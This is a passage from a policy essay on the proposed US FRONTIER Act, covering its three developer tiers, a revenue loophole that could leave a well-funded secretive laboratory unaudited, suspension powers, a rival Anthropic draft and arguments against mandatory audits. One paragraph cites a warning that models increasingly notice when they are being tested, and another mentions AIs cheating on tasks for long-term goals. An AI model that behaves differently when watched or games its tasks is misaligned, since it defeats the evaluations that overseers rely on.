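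The main federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, has the same gap. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors. By early September it had only been referred to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December. Bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Congress had passed no AI law by mid-October.

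The bill sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Report critical safety incidents; publish a transparency report when deploying a model |
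| Large | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue **and** at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past 36 months | Register; publish a safety framework; undergo a yearly compliance audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| Very large | The same, with over $5 billion in revenue **and** at least $10 billion in AI spending | Give a licensed verification organisation continuing access to unredacted records |

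A laboratory that has spent $5 billion and earned nothing stays in the bottom tier because a developer must also meet a revenue threshold to leave it. The laboratory would not be required to have an audit or a safety framework, and it would not have to produce a transparency report until it made a model available to others.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does not define revenue, which leaves room for argument about what counts. A laboratory that kept $1 billion in the bank at 4 per cent would earn about $120 million in interest over three years. If that interest counted as gross revenue, the laboratory could be in the middle tier without having sold anything. The revenue of affiliates also counts, but an affiliate is a company under common control, so an ordinary minority investor's sales would not be included.

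Officials could not close the gap themselves, because the bill would let a new under secretary of commerce raise the thresholds but not lower them. For the computing threshold, the under secretary would have to consider more efficient training methods, which let a developer build the same capability with less computing and are therefore a reason to lower the threshold. If a laboratory found a much more efficient way for models to learn, as SSI hopes to, it could stay under 10²⁶ operations, and the law would not cover it at all.

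One part of the bill would apply to the secret laboratory if it passed that figure. The secretary of commerce could suspend any frontier developer's training, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a present or impending danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. The secretary would be the first outside enforcer of claim C, the promise to stop.

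But the secretary would need to know about the danger. A very large developer's verifier would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The secret laboratory would have no verifier, so officials would depend on whistleblowers and the laboratory's own incident reports. The bill would give the government the power to stop such a laboratory but little chance of learning when to use it. Removing the revenue test from the middle tier, so that $1 billion in spending was enough to qualify, would fix much of this problem.

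Anthropic has drafted a rival bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays a Politico report that the bill would require periodic independent evaluation, but the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### The case against compulsion

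Some people would rather leave developers to regulate themselves. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a path towards a self-regulatory standard, though he thinks it leaves questions open. Trump wrote in September that strong regulation would drive AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

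Small laboratories can fairly object that even a basic audit could take a large part of their budget and keep staff from research. Lawmakers can meet most of this objection by basing the threshold for audits on spending rather than revenue, the usual measure of size, because a rich laboratory may have little revenue. A laboratory that has spent $1 billion in three years could have bought a $1 million audit in each of those years for 0.3 per cent of that sum. Staff time is a harder problem, although *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that standard contracts and a dedicated liaison would reduce the burden.

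The worry about premature standards is stronger. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that results get less reliable as systems become more complex. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to test them without the models noticing. A law that locked in today's tests could force every developer to run tests that reveal little about safety, and the public might mistake the results for proof that the models are safe.

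To avoid this, the FRONTIER Act would have the under secretary review the requirements for safety frameworks every year, and a verifier would lose its licence if technology made its methods obsolete. But verifiers would have to judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, and nobody knows how to calculate that. A laboratory that expects superintelligence to cure every disease could use this standard to justify almost any risk.

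The law can require access and honest reporting without prescribing any test, leaving auditors to choose their methods and improve them with practice. Weak evaluations can also be better than none. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current AIs do not cheat on their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Researchers could not have learned this without models to study.

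Outsiders can learn something from a laboratory's decision to invite an auditor only while the laboratory is free to refuse, so a legal duty to accept audits would remove that signal. An unwilling laboratory would also give the auditor as little as the law allowed. Outsiders would still gain overall if they got the result of a serious audit in exchange. The law therefore has to specify what the auditor may see and publish, or it would only require audits on terms that are harmless to the laboratory.

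The last objection is that laboratories will leave. The usual reply, that companies accept a country's rules to sell there, does not apply to a laboratory that sells nothing. SSI is a small company, and Globes reports that it already has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, so moving its research would be much easier than moving a factory. Its computers would be harder to move. A laboratory that leaves still needs thousands of advanced chips from one of a few suppliers, and an obligation attached to large sales or rentals of those chips could still apply abroad. Such a rule would fail if another supplier sold comparable chips without conditions, or if the laboratory's new method needed so few chips that nobody noticed the purchase.
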